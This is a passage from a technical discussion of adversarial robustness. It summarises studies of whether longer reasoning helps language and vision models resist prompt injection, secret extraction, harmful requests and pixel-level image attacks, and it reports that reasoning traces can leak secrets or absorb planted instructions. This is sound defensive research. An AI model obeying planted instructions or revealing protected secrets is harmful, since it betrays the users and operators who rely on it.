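Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They write these steps in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and each token takes one forward pass. A model that reasons for 16,000 tokens makes 16,000 passes one after another, whereas a transformation search can run most of its candidates at once.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning makes reasoning models harder to attack. They used two early ones from OpenAI, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In one group of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.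 In another task, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained instructions inserted by the attacker.

The experiments varied both the attacker's effort and how long the model reasoned. In many settings, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Sometimes it rose first, probably because a model needs a certain amount of computation to carry out the attacker's instructions.

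The main exception was requests for harmful information. The attacker could often word these so that it was unclear whether an answer broke the rules, and more reasoning did not reduce the success rate. Zaremba and colleagues distinguish these cases from tasks with an unambiguous rule. Transformation search has a similar limit. In both settings, extra computation helps a system apply its standard more reliably, whether that standard is a score or a written rule, but it cannot make up for a standard that yields the wrong answer or none.

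Zaremba and colleagues also distinguish longer reasoning from randomized smoothing and related methods, which have to choose their noise or transformations with the likely attacks in mind. Longer reasoning doesn't require anticipating the attacks, and it usually improves ordinary performance, whereas smoothing lowers it. But it provides no robustness certificate, so their results show only that the attacks they tried became less successful.

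Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of reasoning directly, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The program cut a model off at the limit and asked for its answer. When a model was about to stop early, the program added the word "Wait" so that it would continue.

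With the longest reasoning, the model QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions in about 75% of cases, compared with 35% with the shortest. It protected a secret in its instructions in about 80% of cases, up from 60%. As in the earlier study, refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to their prompts, which explicitly told the model not to follow other instructions. Longer reasoning gave it more chance to notice and apply that rule.

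The result reversed when they judged the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. For a model called R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. In the test with secrets, the same model's robustness fell by roughly 60%. Their explanation is a simple piece of probability. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, then the chance that L tokens reveal it at least once is at least

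1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p = 0.0001, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much harm this does depends on what the attacker wants. A secret is lost as soon as it appears anywhere the attacker can read, whereas a planted instruction may do no damage if the model considers it and then rejects it. Hiding the reasoning helps, but Wu and colleagues point out that carefully worded requests can sometimes draw it out, and that some models call outside tools while they reason, so a bad intermediate step can still have real effects.

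Transformation search has no close counterpart to this problem. Its intermediate products are rotated or rescaled copies of an image the attacker supplied, so the attacker would learn nothing from seeing them. Publishing their scores would be riskier, because the attacker could see how close each wrong candidate came to being selected.

Longer reasoning has done less against attacks on images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, report that in Zaremba and colleagues' test on altered images, the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning. They argue that the drop was small because a model must understand an attacked input before it can reason about it. They propose that extra computation helps more when the parts of the attacked data resemble the training data.

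To test this, the researchers compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. The first had no training on attacked pictures, the second had some and the third had a great deal. They showed each model a photograph with an insult written on it and altered the pixels to make the model repeat the insult. They ran the attack with and without an instruction telling the model to ignore any text in the picture. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps of optimisation. A higher loss means the model is less likely to produce the insult.

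| Training on attacked pictures | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| A great deal | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction greatly helped the model that was already robust but did not help the other two. Each figure averages only two runs, but the differences for the robust model are far larger than the variation between runs. The experiment varies the instruction, not the length of reasoning, so it tests the condition for the hypothesis more than the hypothesis itself.

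In another experiment, McDonald and colleagues varied how long InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters in its language part, reasoned about attacked pictures. Longer reasoning added little robustness. They then retrained only the part that processes images, so that attacked pictures produced nearly the same internal features as clean ones. After that, longer reasoning added significantly more robustness.

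This resembles the requirement that an orbit contain a familiar version of the input, since extra computation can only work with what the model already recognises. A transformation search can produce a familiar version by rotating the picture, but reasoning leaves the picture unchanged, so the network has to change first. An attacker's pixel changes are not rotations or scalings, and no member of the orbit removes them, so a transformation search probably needs the same kind of retraining to resist them.
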